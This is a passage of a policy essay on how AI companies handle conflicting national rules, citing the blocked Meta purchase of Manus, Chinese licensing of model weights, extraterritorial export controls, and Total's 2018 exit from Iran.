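
A company subject to several governments' rules can often comply with all of them by following the strictest. For example, a developer that tests a model for the EU can usually give the same results to the United States. This approach does not work when one government requires what another forbids, or when both want to decide who owns the company.

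Manus is the clearest example so far. Rong recounts that the company, which developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. In December, Meta announced it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks, and in April 2026 the office that screens foreign investment prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it was independent again.

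Moving to Singapore did not free Manus from Chinese control. China based its claim on where the technology came from, and Meta, an American company, could not complete the deal. Announcement No. 48 makes it easier for China to bring such a claim early, because companies must now register certain events in advance, including a change to foreign ownership.

Requests for information can cause the same kind of conflict. If the European Commission wanted the weights of ERNIE 5.0 for a safety evaluation, Baidu would probably need a licence under the Chinese draft to send them. Beijing has already objected to European investigators in another field. In August its justice ministry found that their methods in a subsidy case against the online retailer JD.com amounted to improper extraterritorial jurisdiction, according to the Shenzhen Commerce Development Promotion Centre's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (深圳市商务发展促进中心,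 2026). AI evaluators may be able to avoid this conflict, since many tests need only remote access, which the Chinese draft does not restrict.

States also copy each other's claims over goods made abroad. Geopolitechs' *China's New Restriction on Rare Earths* finds close parallels between China's rules on those metals and American export law. China claimed control of some foreign-made goods if listed Chinese materials made up as little as 0.1% of their value, and of goods that foreigners had made with Chinese processing technology. It later suspended the rules until 10 November 2026. The same reasoning would let Beijing claim control of an American AI product built on Alibaba's Qwen, much as the Diffusion Rule covered foreign models trained on Nvidia chips. The current draft would not cover such a product, because it exempts published models.

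When a company can't obey two governments at once, it tends to obey the one that can hurt it more. In 2018 the United States restored sanctions on Iran, and the EU told European companies not to comply. The French oil company Total left its Iranian gas project anyway. American banks took part in more than 90% of its financing, so it had much more to lose by defying the United States than by defying the EU.

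A French AI developer that depended on American chips would probably make the same choice. That gives Washington real power over it as long as the chips have no good substitute, but each use of that power gives the developer another reason to find one. A Chinese developer that already runs on Huawei chips and sells mainly at home has little reason to obey. To control it, Washington needs Beijing's agreement, as it needed Australia's over the laser process.
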